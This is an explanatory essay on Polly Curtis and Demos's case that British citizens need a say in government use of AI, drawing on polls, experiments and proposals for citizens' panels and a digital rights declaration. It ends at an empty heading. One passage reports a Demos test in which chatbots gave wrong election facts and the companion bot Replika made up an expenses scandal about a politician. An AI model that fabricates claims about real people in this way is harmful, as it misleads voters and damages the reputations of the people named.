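# Polly Curtis on public trust, democratic legitimacy and government use of AI

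## What does Polly Curtis argue about trust, democracy and AI?

Polly Curtis is a British journalist and the chief executive of Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. She argues that a state cannot govern well if its citizens distrust it, and that the public should therefore help decide how government uses new technologies, including artificial intelligence. She spent most of her career in newsrooms. According to NHS ConfedExpo's *Polly Curtis*, a speaker biography, she covered health, social affairs and education at the Guardian, then became its Whitehall editor and later its digital editor. She went on to edit HuffPost UK, became a partner at Tortoise Media and was managing director of PA Media, the national news agency. Her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2022) investigated social services in England. She also sits on the board of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles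 complaints about government departments and the NHS. Its profile of her, *Polly Curtis*, describes her lasting interest as "how the state's powers impact ordinary people". Her predecessor at Demos was Polly Mackenzie, who led it from 2018 to 2022, according to IPPR's *Polly Mackenzie*.

Demos, an educational charity founded in 1993, says its mission is to "upgrade democracy in the UK". Smart Thinking's *Demos*, an entry in a directory of think tanks, lists four areas of work: everyday democracy, public service reform, the "citizen economy" and the health of the information people rely on. AI bears on all four. The Demos staff mentioned below include Miriam Levin, who directs its participatory programmes; Hannah Perry, interim director of its technology arm, Demos Digital; and Jess Sargeant, director of policy. Demos also publishes outside writers, who do not always agree with Curtis or with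 one another.

### Trust and legitimacy

In this debate, trust means a person's belief that an institution will act competently, honestly and in that person's interest. Surveys usually measure it with a single question, even though it has several parts. In an analysis of the complaint that "Britain is broken", Henley Business School separates doubts about whether leaders can deliver, suspicion of their motives, and low confidence in institutions such as the House of Commons. These problems need different remedies. A tax website that works may persuade people that officials are competent, but it won't reassure someone who thinks ministers are in politics for themselves.

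A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it even if they dislike it. Someone who voted for the losing party and thinks the new chancellor is a liar can still accept that the budget is binding because Parliament passed it. The budget is then legitimate even though that person doesn't trust the government. A decision can also lack legitimacy when people trust the institution that made it. If a well-liked hospital gives its patients' records to a software company without telling anyone, the patients go on trusting the hospital, but they never had a reason to accept the transfer, and many would object if they knew.

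Writers around Demos recognise the difference between trust and legitimacy but don't always keep to it. A Financial Times article on citizens' assemblies, republished by Today in the Markets, announced a coming Demos white paper and treated the two as separate benefits. It argued that policy made with the people it affects has more legitimacy, and that the process can also help rebuild trust. Levin, however, moves directly from falling trust to the difficulty of governing "with legitimacy". That step needs an argument, because a poor survey score shows that people doubt the government, but not whether they have reason to reject its decisions.

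### What the government wants from AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto made a modest promise of "data-driven public services" with strong safeguards, which Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright quote in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was far more ambitious. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took up its fifty recommendations on computing power, public data and the growth of British AI companies. For public services, the plan proposed to "scan, pilot, scale", which meant looking for promising tools, trying them quickly and spreading the ones that worked.

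In *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025), the campaigning group The Citizens objected to the rapid embedding of private companies' tools in health and education. It took Starmer's visit to the American data company Palantir as a sign of how central such firms were to his agenda.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, as Tudor (2026) reported in *Britain's New Prime Minister Sees Proportional Representation as a Cure to Polarization*. The digital brief then moved from the science department to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026). The government kept its ambition for AI through both changes. The October 2026 version of its biography of a senior official, *Emily Middleton* (2024), still lists public sector adoption of AI among her duties at the Government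 Digital Service. On 10 November 2026 the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, gave a lecture on "rewiring the state". Sargeant's response, in Demos' *Cabinet Secretary's lecture on the future civil service* (2026), welcomed the aim of using AI to make public services "more human" but found Romeo's solutions too small. Sargeant wanted the civil service to involve citizens in making policy to win back trust.

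### The democratic doom loop

Demos calls the underlying problem the "democratic doom loop". Levin describes it in *How to reverse the democratic doom loop*, a 2026 article in The New World. People feel unheard and disengage from politics. Politicians, facing a public that distrusts them, either retreat into "paternalistic top-down delivery", where government settles the policy and presents it as finished, or avoid the hard decision. Both responses weaken delivery, because a policy without public support may collapse as soon as it reaches the people it affects, and postponing a decision leaves the problem unsolved. Poor delivery lowers trust again, leaving the next minister in a worse position.

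The loop combines the claims that bad services reduce trust in government and that distrust causes bad government. The first is close to common sense. The second is more distinctive but harder to establish, because a British government with a large majority can pass almost any law it likes. Distrust mostly takes away what a government needs after a law passes, such as people's cooperation and their patience while a reform takes effect. Alternatively, a stagnant economy could leave public services short of money and worsen public opinion at the same time. Trust and delivery would then fall together even if neither had much effect on the other.

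AI fits the loop because much of its use in government depends on cooperation. For example, a department might want to link health and benefits records so that a model can pick out the people who need help. It needs the data, staff who will act on the model's suggestions, and claimants who will tolerate some mistakes while it improves. If people already suspect the department's motives, some will object to the linking and others will withhold what data they can. The minister can drop the scheme, and lose whatever help it would have given claimants, or push it through. In the second case, every wrong decision will seem to confirm people's suspicions, and the next proposal will start with less goodwill.

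In the trade magazine Computing, *Breaking the doom loop* also locates the problem in institutions, which few people trust to deploy AI "wisely and for their benefit", rather than in the technology. Tariq Khan, chief digital officer of Camden council in London, told the magazine that he wanted to avoid the impression of AI being "done to people rather than with them". Perry described the avoidance side of the loop in January 2026, when she said that divisive debates had stalled policy on AI and copyright, on safety standards for chatbots and on digital ID. She said government could get through these debates by involving citizens at key points in the governance of AI. She also thought AI-based technology "could be part of the solution to reversing democratic decline", and cited Demos's trials of AI-supported deliberation, including the Waves project with Camden.

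Levin, in The New World, expects agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to be another test of government's capacity for what she calls "trusted governance". She describes agentic AI as on the horizon, but Computing already lists claims handling at the insurer AXA among its uses.

### How Curtis's view of AI developed

Curtis described a similar loop, before AI was involved, in an April 2022 Guardian article about child deaths and the failures of England's social services. *Polly Curtis*, journalist.net's digest of her published work, summarises the article as an account of spending cuts, overloaded social workers and rigid procedures. Together these had produced a cycle in which the state removed too many children from their families and still left others unprotected. The loss of community trust was one reason the system could no longer do its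 job.

Curtis set out an early view of AI in the same newspaper in July 2023, under the headline "Artificial intelligence is powering politics – but it could also reboot democracy". According to the digest, she saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity. Properly governed, it could improve the quality of information, strengthen participation and mend relations between citizens and politicians. Her example of an existing tool was Polis, which maps where large groups agree. But she argued that commercial incentives were driving most development, and that companies have little reason to build for democratic agreement when their customers are paying for something else. She did not expect the law to correct this, because the British bills of the time dealt with online safety, digital markets and data, and did not aim to protect democracy. She warned that without deliberate action, AI could deepen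 distrust and weaken democratic systems.

This article is mainly about AI, and its main complaint is the missing law. Seven months later, *In the UK, citizens' assemblies could help to repair toxic political culture* (Curtis, 2024) listed AI as one of a "dizzying array of policy challenges", alongside the climate and broken public services, and described a deeper crisis "of faith in democracy" behind them all. If that crisis does underlie the other problems, a better AI law would be only a partial remedy, because the government passing it would still lack the public's confidence.

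*Polly Curtis* records that in a July 2024 Guardian article on Taiwan, she credited the country's recovery of trust after protesters occupied its parliament in 2014 to openness, bringing the protesters into government, and digital tools such as Polis. She concluded that Britain needed to involve citizens more deeply, as well as deliver policies and tighten ethical standards. She therefore disagrees with a common view in Westminster that voters will trust government again once services improve.

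Taiwan is weaker evidence than it looks that new methods of participation raise trust. Curtis's article gave approval ratings above 70 per cent, while Levin, in The New World, reports that trust in government rose from 9 to 91 per cent over ten years. Approval and trust are different measures, and neither shows what caused the change. A different party also took power in 2016, so the new methods of participation were not the only change.

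The same month, *Citizens' White Paper* (Levin, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) set out how national government could work with citizens on policy, keeping the technology in the background. One of Curtis's co-authors, writing for the participation charity Involve, contrasted the "huge opportunity of civic tech" that Curtis had described in the Guardian with the "sober, well evidenced roadmap" they chose to write together. Curtis evidently wrote more hopefully about the tools on her own than in the joint paper. She is also credited on *Trustwatch 2024*, which APO's *Polly Curtis*, a list of her Demos publications, describes as a guide to the causes of low political trust and to strategies for rebuilding it.

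By July 2025 the relationship between citizen and state had become the subject in its own right. Curtis's paper *Upgrading democracy* (2025) describes that relationship as broken and proposes six lines of inquiry for repairing it:

- everyday democracy, meaning wider use of participatory and deliberative policymaking
- public services for people
- empowered communities
- information for democracy
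- "optimising to depolarise"
- the role of citizens

None of the six headings mentions AI. The most clearly relevant are the first, which would cover public decisions about technology, and the fourth, because AI systems increasingly supply and filter what people read. Levin uses Curtis's phrase about "optimising" to mean building things together with people one disagrees with, rather than anything specific to software. On the day the paper came out, Curtis discussed it with the journalist Rafael Behr in Larchmont Productions' podcast *How to break the 'democratic doom loop'*, which presented repairing that relationship as urgent.

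Curtis had widened her remedies again by June 2026, when she wrote in the Guardian that Britain was in a doom loop and that a "hope loop" was possible. *Polly Curtis* lists her proposals, which include proportional representation, compulsory voting, more participation, better services, stronger information systems and a new settlement between citizens, the state and markets. Burnham has since promised some form of proportional representation after the next election. Geoff Mulgan, the founding director of Demos, doubts that it would do much about distrust. He points out in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century* (2026) that the many countries with proportional systems have nearly all of Britain's troubles.

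AI was once the subject of Curtis's argument and is now one example of it. The 2023 worry about commercial incentives remains, and the call for a new settlement with markets seems to continue it. The declaration on digital rights that she and Demos want Britain to adopt continues it more directly.

### The argument in steps

Curtis makes her case informally, in newspaper articles and policy papers. Below is a rough reconstruction of her argument in order, with some of the connecting steps taken from Levin and Perry.

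1. Many people in Britain distrust politicians and political institutions. (Empirical)
2. A distrusted government tends to avoid hard decisions or to impose them. (Empirical)
3. Avoiding and imposing both lead to worse results, which lower trust further. (Empirical)
4. Government use of AI depends on public cooperation, so the same thing happens there: people resist, and imposing the technology deepens their distrust. (Empirical)
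5. Commercial incentives will not by themselves turn AI towards democratic purposes. (Empirical)
6. People ought to have a say in decisions that affect them, above all where the choice is between values and expertise cannot settle it. (Moral)
7. Involving citizens well produces better policy and more trust. (Empirical)

The conclusion is that government should bring the public into decisions about AI, with elected politicians keeping the final word.

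The argument depends mostly on its last two premises, which support the conclusion independently. Even if the seventh were false and citizens' panels did nothing for trust, people would still have a claim to be heard under the sixth. Without the sixth, the case for involving them would depend on results, and a minister who found a cheaper way to raise trust, such as advertising or better services, could justifiably drop participation.

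It also matters which of the two a government has in mind. Computing recommends rebuilding trust as "the only path to sustainable AI adoption", which assumes that adoption is the goal. Curtis's argument does not need that assumption. Citizens with a real say may decide that a department should not adopt a system, and on the sixth premise that would be a good outcome. A government interested only in adoption would count it as a failure, and would be tempted to ask the public how to introduce a system when people disagreed about whether to have it.

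### Tinline's objection: anger at the wrong target

The third premise assumes that people blame the state when things go wrong, and that the state mostly deserves it. Phil Tinline, an author and journalist, disputes this in *The digital-democratic doom loop* (2026), an essay that Demos itself published. He accepts that trust in the state is falling, but argues that stagnation and inequality have made people angry, and that they increasingly direct this anger at democratic institutions when it belongs with private power, especially the large technology companies. He traces this misdirected blame to old populist techniques, which social media greatly intensified after the 2008 financial crash. He argues that the platforms amplify outrage, blur the line between fact and falsehood and weaken journalism, and that the companies that own them grow more powerful as this happens.

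This is a problem for any plan that works on the state alone. The hope loop depends on people noticing when government improves and giving it credit. If people learn about government through channels that reward anger, a department could consult widely and run its AI systems carefully, and still change hardly anyone's opinion of it. Tinline proposes rebalancing public and private power and building new platforms to support deliberation and reliable knowledge. *Work in Progress* (2026), a Demos guest paper by Mulgan and Alex Fischer of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network, makes a partly similar case for investing in "cognitive infrastructure" to help democracies pool what their citizens know.

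Calling anger at the state "misdirected" implies that somebody has worked out where the blame belongs. Some of that anger is clearly aimed at the right target; Curtis's reporting on children's services described failures that social media companies did not cause. Curtis also looks beyond the state. She considered the commercial incentives behind AI in 2023, and her 2026 proposals include markets. Tinline's essay does, however, rule out a narrower reading of her argument, that public participation in government decisions would be enough to restore trust.

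The two targets are also hard to separate with AI, because departments buy much of what they use from the companies Tinline has in mind. Palantir, whose offices Starmer visited, supplies the data platform of the NHS in England. A patient who objects to that arrangement may object only to the supplier, not to the hospital's competence or motives. Giving that patient a say over how the hospital uses the software would not address the objection unless it also covered the choice of company and the terms of the contract.

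## Does low trust limit what government can do with AI?

Low trust has deprived British public bodies of some of the data and cooperation that AI depends on, but there is much less evidence that it has stopped them from adopting AI. Most of what researchers know comes from opinion polls, which measure how people feel about politicians or technology. The doom loop also requires those feelings to change what a department can do.

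### How many people distrust politicians?

Demos's own figures come from a survey of 2,073 UK adults on 7–9 June 2024, about four weeks before the general election. In the summary of the *Citizens' White Paper*, Levin and colleagues report that 76 per cent had little or no trust in politicians to make decisions in the best interests of people in the UK, but they later write that only 43 per cent believe politicians do this. The two figures seem to answer the same question, and if they do, they can't both be right. The appendix lists ten things people might trust politicians to do, only one of which mentions best interests, but it gives no results that would settle the matter. Perhaps 43 per cent was the share who chose the lowest answer and someone later misdescribed it, but that is a guess.

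The paper also reports, in a single sentence, the results of two different questions. It found that 77 per cent of people had little or no trust in politicians to keep their promises, and 48 per cent doubted that politicians would be honest about the limits they face. The 48 per cent figure looks low, because 77 per cent had little or no trust in politicians on the very similar question of whether they would be honest about the scale of the country's problems.

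Other survey evidence also shows low trust. NatCen's *Britain's democracy*, part of the long-running British Social Attitudes series, found that the 2024 election had failed to restore confidence. A record low of 12 per cent trusted governments always or most of the time to put the nation's interests above their party's.

All of this concerns politicians, and people may judge the rest of the state differently. A 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the science and technology department, found that 75 per cent of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns, and 72 per cent with "government" doing so. The wording is very mild, since it leaves out what officials would do with the patterns. But the results suggest that contempt for politicians doesn't automatically extend to everything the state does with data.

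### Deepfakes and chatbots in elections

Demos returned to polling in 2026 with a survey about AI and elections. According to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026), the company questioned 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May, just before the local and devolved elections. Cooke (2026) reported the main results in The Independent:

- 30 per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician, which works out at about 16.5 million people
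- 16 per cent had seen such content more than five times
- 39 per cent were unsure whether they had seen any
- 43 per cent were not confident that they could spot a deepfake, against 38 per cent who were
- 42 per cent worried about the effect of deepfakes on the elections, against 23 per cent who did not

The 30 per cent figure measures how many people think they saw a deepfake. Some will have missed a good fake, and others will have taken a real but embarrassing clip for a false one. With so many people unsure of their own judgement, the true share could be well above or below 30 per cent.

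*Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reported that one in five voters had used an AI service to find out about the elections. Almost half worried that chatbots were spreading inaccurate information, and a similar share did not trust AI tools on elections. They had good reason to worry. When Demos researchers put questions to five AI services on a single day before the Scottish election, 34.1 per cent of the answers contained factual errors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. ChatGPT got the date of the election wrong by more than two months, and Replika, a companion chatbot, made up an expenses scandal.

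The survey measures trust in information and provides almost no evidence about trust in government services. A voter who ignores what a chatbot says about a candidate may be happy for a hospital to use AI to read scans. The results matter more for Tinline's objection, because people who can't tell whether a clip of a minister is genuine will find it harder to judge what the government has done.

### What people expect of AI in public services

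Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked more directly about government in an Opinium survey of 2,050 UK adults on 19–21 November 2025. Nesta announced that 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, but its *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, which appears to describe the same survey, gives the figure as 23 per cent. Neither account explains the difference or gives the wording of the question, so the only safe conclusion is that fewer than half expressed this trust.

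Nesta does give the wording of another question, in which people had to choose between two views. Some 41 per cent leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven" and that the public sector should keep away from it. Only 29 per cent leaned towards the view that AI could transform services and should be widely adopted. Someone who thinks AI is unproven and so wants a few careful trials agrees with half of the first view and none of the second. The 41 per cent probably includes many such people, and a department could win them over.

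Support also varies by service, and people seem most wary where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or income. More people supported than opposed AI in the NHS (38 to 31 per cent), but more opposed than supported it in policing and criminal justice (38 to 28 per cent). NatCen found that concern about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44 per cent in 2022/23 to 59 per cent in 2024/25, the largest rise among the six technologies it covered.

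The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI quickly, worked with the pollster Ipsos to survey 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) report in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that 39 per cent saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as more of an opportunity. Their best-known finding is that 38 per cent gave lack of trust in what generative AI tools produce as a reason for not using them. That figure is weak evidence of whether people trust a government department.

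The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey across the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries. The survey asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. People were more confident that AI would make government efficient than that government would use it properly. On average, 43 per cent were confident of better-tailored services and 42 per cent of lower costs. Fewer were confident that government would treat people fairly (35 per cent), be open about its use of AI (34 per cent) or protect personal information (32 per cent).

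Across the OECD, 35 per cent of respondents were confident of none of the six outcomes, and in the United Kingdom over 40 per cent were. The OECD's label for this group, "very skeptical", is too strong, because the OECD counted only scores of 6 to 10 out of 10 as confidence. The group therefore includes anyone who gave the neutral answer of 5 every time. Around a quarter of answers to each question were neutral or "don't know".

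The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, as Curtis's argument would predict, but countries with high trust are not reliably more optimistic than countries with low trust. Norway, whose government usually scores well on trust, is in the same sceptical group as Britain. If low trust were the main obstacle to public acceptance of AI, Norwegians ought to be more optimistic. The strongest predictor by far was the narrower confidence that government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This is still a correlation between opinions that the same people gave in the same survey, and a generally cheerful respondent will score high on both.

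### An experiment on trust and control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran an experiment with 1,201 people in the UK, varying the AI to see whether it changed their trust in government. They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and dropped three people who failed both attention checks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever results suit them.

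Each participant read three scenarios about government tasks: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. Each scenario had five versions, and participants saw one at random. The tax versions are listed below, with the average scores for lost control across all three scenarios. Higher scores mean people felt less in control.

| Version | What participants read about tax | Lost control (1–7) |
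|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Staff check returns by hand, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | AI checks returns in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and costs fall | about 4.50 |
| Benefits plus dependency | The office has laid off its auditors, and those who remain can't correct the AI or return to the old system | 5.43 |
| Benefits plus no real appeal | Officials approve the AI's decisions unread, and a citizen must sue to get a human review | 5.36 |
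| Benefits plus secrecy | The manufacturer won't disclose how the AI works, and the AI gives no reasons | 5.43 |

After each scenario, participants also rated how far they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make "quick and good decisions". Trust rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 when AI brought only benefits. When the scenario added one of the three problems to those benefits, trust fell below its level with human officials.

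Demand for AI also varied with the scenario. In the version with human officials, 45.4 per cent of people wanted the state to use more AI. That fell to 23 per cent in the benefits-only version, probably because the state in that scenario already used the AI people wanted. In the three versions with problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted the state to use less.

Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". Early efficiency gains encourage a government to use AI more widely, wider use makes the problems more visible, and trust then falls. This resembles the doom loop, but it starts with good delivery. The findings support Curtis's worry about technology imposed from above, because faster refunds did not make up for decisions that nobody could check, reverse or challenge. Even the version that mentioned no problems left people feeling less in control.

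But the result for benefits alone is awkward for Curtis, because trust rose even though nobody in that version consulted the public. A minister who believes that voters will accept government use of AI once services improve could cite this experiment, though the argument would be harder to make if something went wrong.

The experiment has other limits. The problem versions are vivid, and the one about appeals ends by describing a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described human officials who were equally secretive or impossible to challenge, so some of the fall in trust may be a reaction to bad administration of any kind. Participants also judged an imaginary government minutes after reading about it. Most importantly, the experiment tests only how AI affects trust. Curtis's fourth premise also depends on the claim that existing distrust makes AI harder to introduce, and testing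 that requires evidence from actual projects.

### Has distrust stopped a project?

The best-known British case is a 2021 plan to collect patients' records from GP surgeries in England for planning and research. In *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, cites it as an example of what happens when people don't trust how their data is used. She writes that a backlash led three million people to opt out of sharing their data, but she gives no NHS source for the number, so it is best taken as approximate.

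Three million is roughly one in twenty people in England. That leaves a very large dataset, but the people who opt out may differ from those who stay in. If patients with a stigmatised illness are more likely to leave, a model trained on the remaining records will be less reliable for that illness, possibly without anyone noticing. Those who stayed in did not necessarily approve, because an opt-out scheme includes people who have never heard of it.

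The case is therefore evidence that distrust made a project worse, but not that distrust stopped it. It also concerned data collection in general, and AI was only one possible use of the data. Some people who opted out may have trusted their GP completely but objected to whoever else might see their records.

Parker gives a clearer example of projects that did stop. In 2020, when pupils could not sit exams because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to help set A-level grades in England, and students protested. Parker says this led to several other AI projects in education being shelved because of anxiety about public trust. She does not name them, so it's hard to know how far along they were or whether they were worth continuing. Still, this is an example of low trust making government timid about AI, which is one half of the doom loop.

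Low trust among staff can also limit a project, and polls of the general public don't measure it. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers who used predictive tools in children's services. One described hesitating to act when a system called OneView flagged a family, because nothing had happened to the family and it was unclear what to say on the phone. A council can buy the software and still get little from it if social workers don't think its warnings justify a visit.

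Courts have also stopped projects, for reasons that may be unrelated to public opinion. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect possible benefit fraud until a court found that it had unlawfully combined data from different sources. Public support would not have made the system lawful. Gilbert and Zandermann present SyRI as a lesson in public trust and say it led to false accusations against about 26,000 people, but the OECD gives that figure, as 26,000 families, for a separate Dutch benefits scandal.

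Despite these cases, many government AI projects have gone ahead. The OECD counts thousands under way in its member countries. It lists public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the 200 uses of AI that it reviewed, but that doesn't mean those projects were cancelled. British ministers have also continued with AI, even though confidence in Britain is unusually low. Distrust seems to do most damage where a system needs people to hand over data or act on its advice, and least where a department can install back-office software without asking the public.

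### Does using AI build trust?

The Tony Blair Institute accepts that low trust is a problem but proposes a different solution. Gilbert and Zandermann argue that people will come to trust AI as they learn to use it and see it improve things they care about, such as waiting times for medical appointments. They want government to concentrate on such uses, test systems openly, regulate them properly and train people from all backgrounds. They also say that marketing is no substitute for trustworthy systems, and that public participation in choosing and designing uses of AI would help. They differ from Curtis mainly in their priorities. They value trust chiefly as a means to faster adoption, whereas Curtis thinks people should have a say even if it slows adoption down.

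Their main evidence is that people who use AI view it more favourably. Among working adults, 56 per cent of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it at work every week. Weekly users were also 20 per cent more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society, after controlling for age, income, education and other differences.

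None of this shows whether trust or use came first. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, and those who fear it stay away. Gilbert and Zandermann concede that the relationship is "potentially circular", but add that it matters for adoption whatever the cause. But the case for training depends on the cause. If trust mostly leads to use, lessons in writing prompts will teach sceptics a skill without changing their minds. The Oxford Internet Institute quotes Helen Margetts, a guest author on the paper, as linking enthusiasm for AI closely to confidence that public bodies will manage and regulate it. If her explanation is right, a good regulator would do more to build trust than a chatbot course.

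Gilbert and Zandermann themselves distinguish between choosing to use an AI tool and having one used on you. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals can ignore a bad suggestion or close the window. A benefits claimant can do neither when a department's model flags their claim, and may not even know that the model exists. Experience with tools they chose therefore gives people little reason to trust the ones government uses on them. The OECD found that even people who knew AI well had positive expectations of government's use of it in only two of the six areas it covered. Like everyone else with some knowledge of AI, they were more likely to expect better services and lower costs than fairness, openness or privacy.

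The claim about visible benefits has better support, though from Wuttke's experiment rather than the institute's survey. Participants in the experiment were randomly assigned to read about the benefits, so prior enthusiasm for AI can't explain the rise in trust. A fair test of the claim about use would also need random assignment. For example, a council could offer training to a random half of its residents and, some months later, ask all residents how much they trusted the council's own AI.

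## How would Curtis give citizens a say over AI?

Curtis has backed two proposals. The *Citizens' White Paper* of July 2024, which she wrote with Miriam Levin, Sarah Castell and Hana Kapetanovic, proposes involving randomly chosen citizens in particular decisions across many areas of policy, including AI. A later campaign calls for a national declaration of digital rights, which would set out principles for all such decisions.

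For the White Paper, Levin and colleagues interviewed seven former ministers or shadow ministers and ten current or former senior civil servants. They ran a workshop with another 14 civil servants, commissioned the June 2024 poll, and talked to 34 members of the public in groups sorted by voting habits. Most of the recommendations came from a two-and-a-half-day design session with 22 academics, policymakers and practitioners. The interviews are good evidence of what ministers and officials worry about, but weaker evidence that the remedy works, since several of the people who designed it study or run such exercises professionally.

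### How much power would citizens have?

Levin and colleagues use a five-step scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Step | What government promises | With a new AI tool, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A department announces that it will use the tool |
| Consult | To listen and give feedback | It asks for comments on its plan |
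| Involve | To reflect people's concerns in the options | Claimants work with officials on what could go wrong |
| Collaborate | To follow people's advice as far as possible | Citizens and officials develop the options and look for the best one together |
| Empower | To do what people decide | Citizens vote and the result binds the department |

The co-authors define participatory policymaking as covering "involve" and "collaborate". They exclude "empower" because they think elected politicians should make national decisions, and they want to strengthen representative democracy rather than compete with it. The drawback is that the minister also decides how far it is "possible" to follow the public's advice.

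### What would government set up?

The White Paper has nine recommendations. The main ones are:

- five citizens' panels of 100 people, one for each of the "mission boards" through which the Starmer government planned to pursue its main goals
- a standing pool of at least 2,500 randomly selected people, so that departments need not recruit from scratch each time
- a central team to help departments involve the public
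- at least three national citizens' assemblies, which are one-off gatherings on difficult questions, in the government's first term
- a duty to consider participation, under which officials preparing a bill would have to show how they had involved the public or explain why they hadn't

The duty would leave out most government uses of AI, because a department rarely needs a new law to buy software. A less prominent proposal would cover more of them. Officials would complete the same assessment before sending advice to ministers, and the Treasury would expect business cases to show how affected people had taken part.

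Levin and colleagues estimate that the whole package would cost £21.9 million to £31.2 million in the first year. The mission panels account for £8 million to £12 million of that, since each would meet for 16 days a year. The money would come from existing consultation and research budgets. The upper figure is just under 6 per cent of what civil departments spent on policy research in 2022. The total is better read as a rough price for the package than as a first-year budget. It includes all three assemblies, although the co-authors planned only one for the first year, and leaves out the independent standards body they wanted later.

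### Would people take part?

In the poll, 63 per cent said they would be likely to accept an invitation from government to take part. The biggest deterrent was the belief that government wouldn't listen, which 41 per cent said would make them less likely to accept. Distrust of politicians made little difference. Of those who had no trust in politicians on any of the poll's measures, 60 per cent said they would probably accept, compared with 67 per cent of more trusting people.

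The 63 per cent figure is probably too high for the panels the co-authors have in mind. The invitation in the poll was for "a few evenings", far less than 16 days a year, and saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to taking part.

Levin and colleagues discuss poll results on public services, moral questions, infrastructure and defence, and their discussion groups talked about housing, assisted dying and defence. Later evidence on AI comes from Nesta, whose November 2025 survey found that 52 per cent wanted government to consult the public before introducing AI in the public sector, while only 20 per cent would leave the decision to experts. This shows demand for public consultation, although supporting it is easier than giving up a weekend to take part.

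### How a panel on one AI tool might work

AI is one of eleven topics the co-authors suggest for public deliberation. They propose asking what guardrails would keep its use safe and ethical, and they think such questions about the future carry "lower levels of political risk". Lower risk may make ministers more willing to try deliberation, but it may also lead them to hand over only the questions they care least about.

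The White Paper sketches a citizens' assembly on AI and big data in healthcare, which would take six to eight months and end with a national poll to test its recommendations. A panel on a single tool would have a narrower job. The illustration below uses invented figures and is based on the co-authors' six criteria: commitment, time, the right people, facilitated deliberation, independence and transparency.

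The department in the earlier example wants to link health and benefits records, in this case to find people who are missing out on help.

1. Before signing a contract, the minister publishes the question: should the department use this model, and if so, on what conditions? "No" must be a possible answer. The minister also says what is out of scope, such as the level of benefits, and promises a detailed reply.
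2. Officials draw 100 people from the standing pool to reflect the population, with some extra places for claimants and disabled people. The department pays them for their time and covers childcare.
3. An independent group checks the agenda, the speakers and the briefing papers, and the department publishes all three.
4. Over several weekends, the panel questions officials, the supplier, claimants and critics of the scheme.
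5. Trained facilitators take the panel through the trade-offs. On a cautious setting, the model finds 300 of the 500 people missing out in one town and wrongly contacts 100 others. On a broader setting, it finds 450 and wrongly contacts 2,000.
6. The panel recommends the cautious setting, regular publication of error rates, and a ban on using the results to cut anyone's benefits. The minister answers each point with reasons, and the panel meets again later to check what happened.

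In the fifth step, citizens add something that experts can't. An engineer can measure how often the model is wrong, but has no special authority on whether reaching 150 more people justifies sending 1,900 more unwelcome letters about people's health.

The co-authors estimate that a panel for one department would cost £100,000 to £200,000 in its first year if the standing pool already existed. The first step would be harder to secure than the money, because a department that has already chosen its supplier will struggle to treat "no" as a real option.

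### The declaration on digital rights

A representative panel can still recommend something unfair. If the model made most of its mistakes with people who have a rare illness, a panel of 100 might include nobody with that illness and might accept the errors. Rights are meant to protect people in that position.

In February 2025 Curtis signed an open letter calling on the government to develop and adopt a UK declaration of digital rights and principles. She and Demos want this to be a non-binding statement, adopted after public deliberation. The background research was *Advancing Digital Rights in 2025*, a report the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative produced with Demos. The government of South Korea, which has its own digital rights charter, supported the report.

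A year later, Demos' *A declaration on digital rights* (2026) made a broader case, drawing on over 40 experts in technology and human rights. It described how data-driven technologies were undermining seven human rights and made five recommendations:

- a UK declaration to guide future technology policy and law
- binding regulation, based on human rights, across all sectors
- "red lines" ruling out the uses of technology that most seriously threaten people's basic rights
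- openness about how organisations use these systems, clear responsibility for the results, and remedies for people harmed
- a real role for the public in governing technology, including AI

The binding regulation matters most for people an AI system has harmed, because they can't sue a department for ignoring a non-binding declaration. The declaration could still be useful earlier, as a public standard for judging a new bill or contract.

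The government has not taken up the proposal for a declaration. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a House of Lords question about the Demos report by saying that the Human Rights Act already protects people and that courts apply it flexibly to new technology. She also pointed to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed, but did not mention adopting a declaration (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, 2026).

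Six months later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was much less satisfied with existing law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI would have no means of redress. The committee's findings support Demos's case for binding rules more than its case for a declaration.

### Objections from ministers and officials

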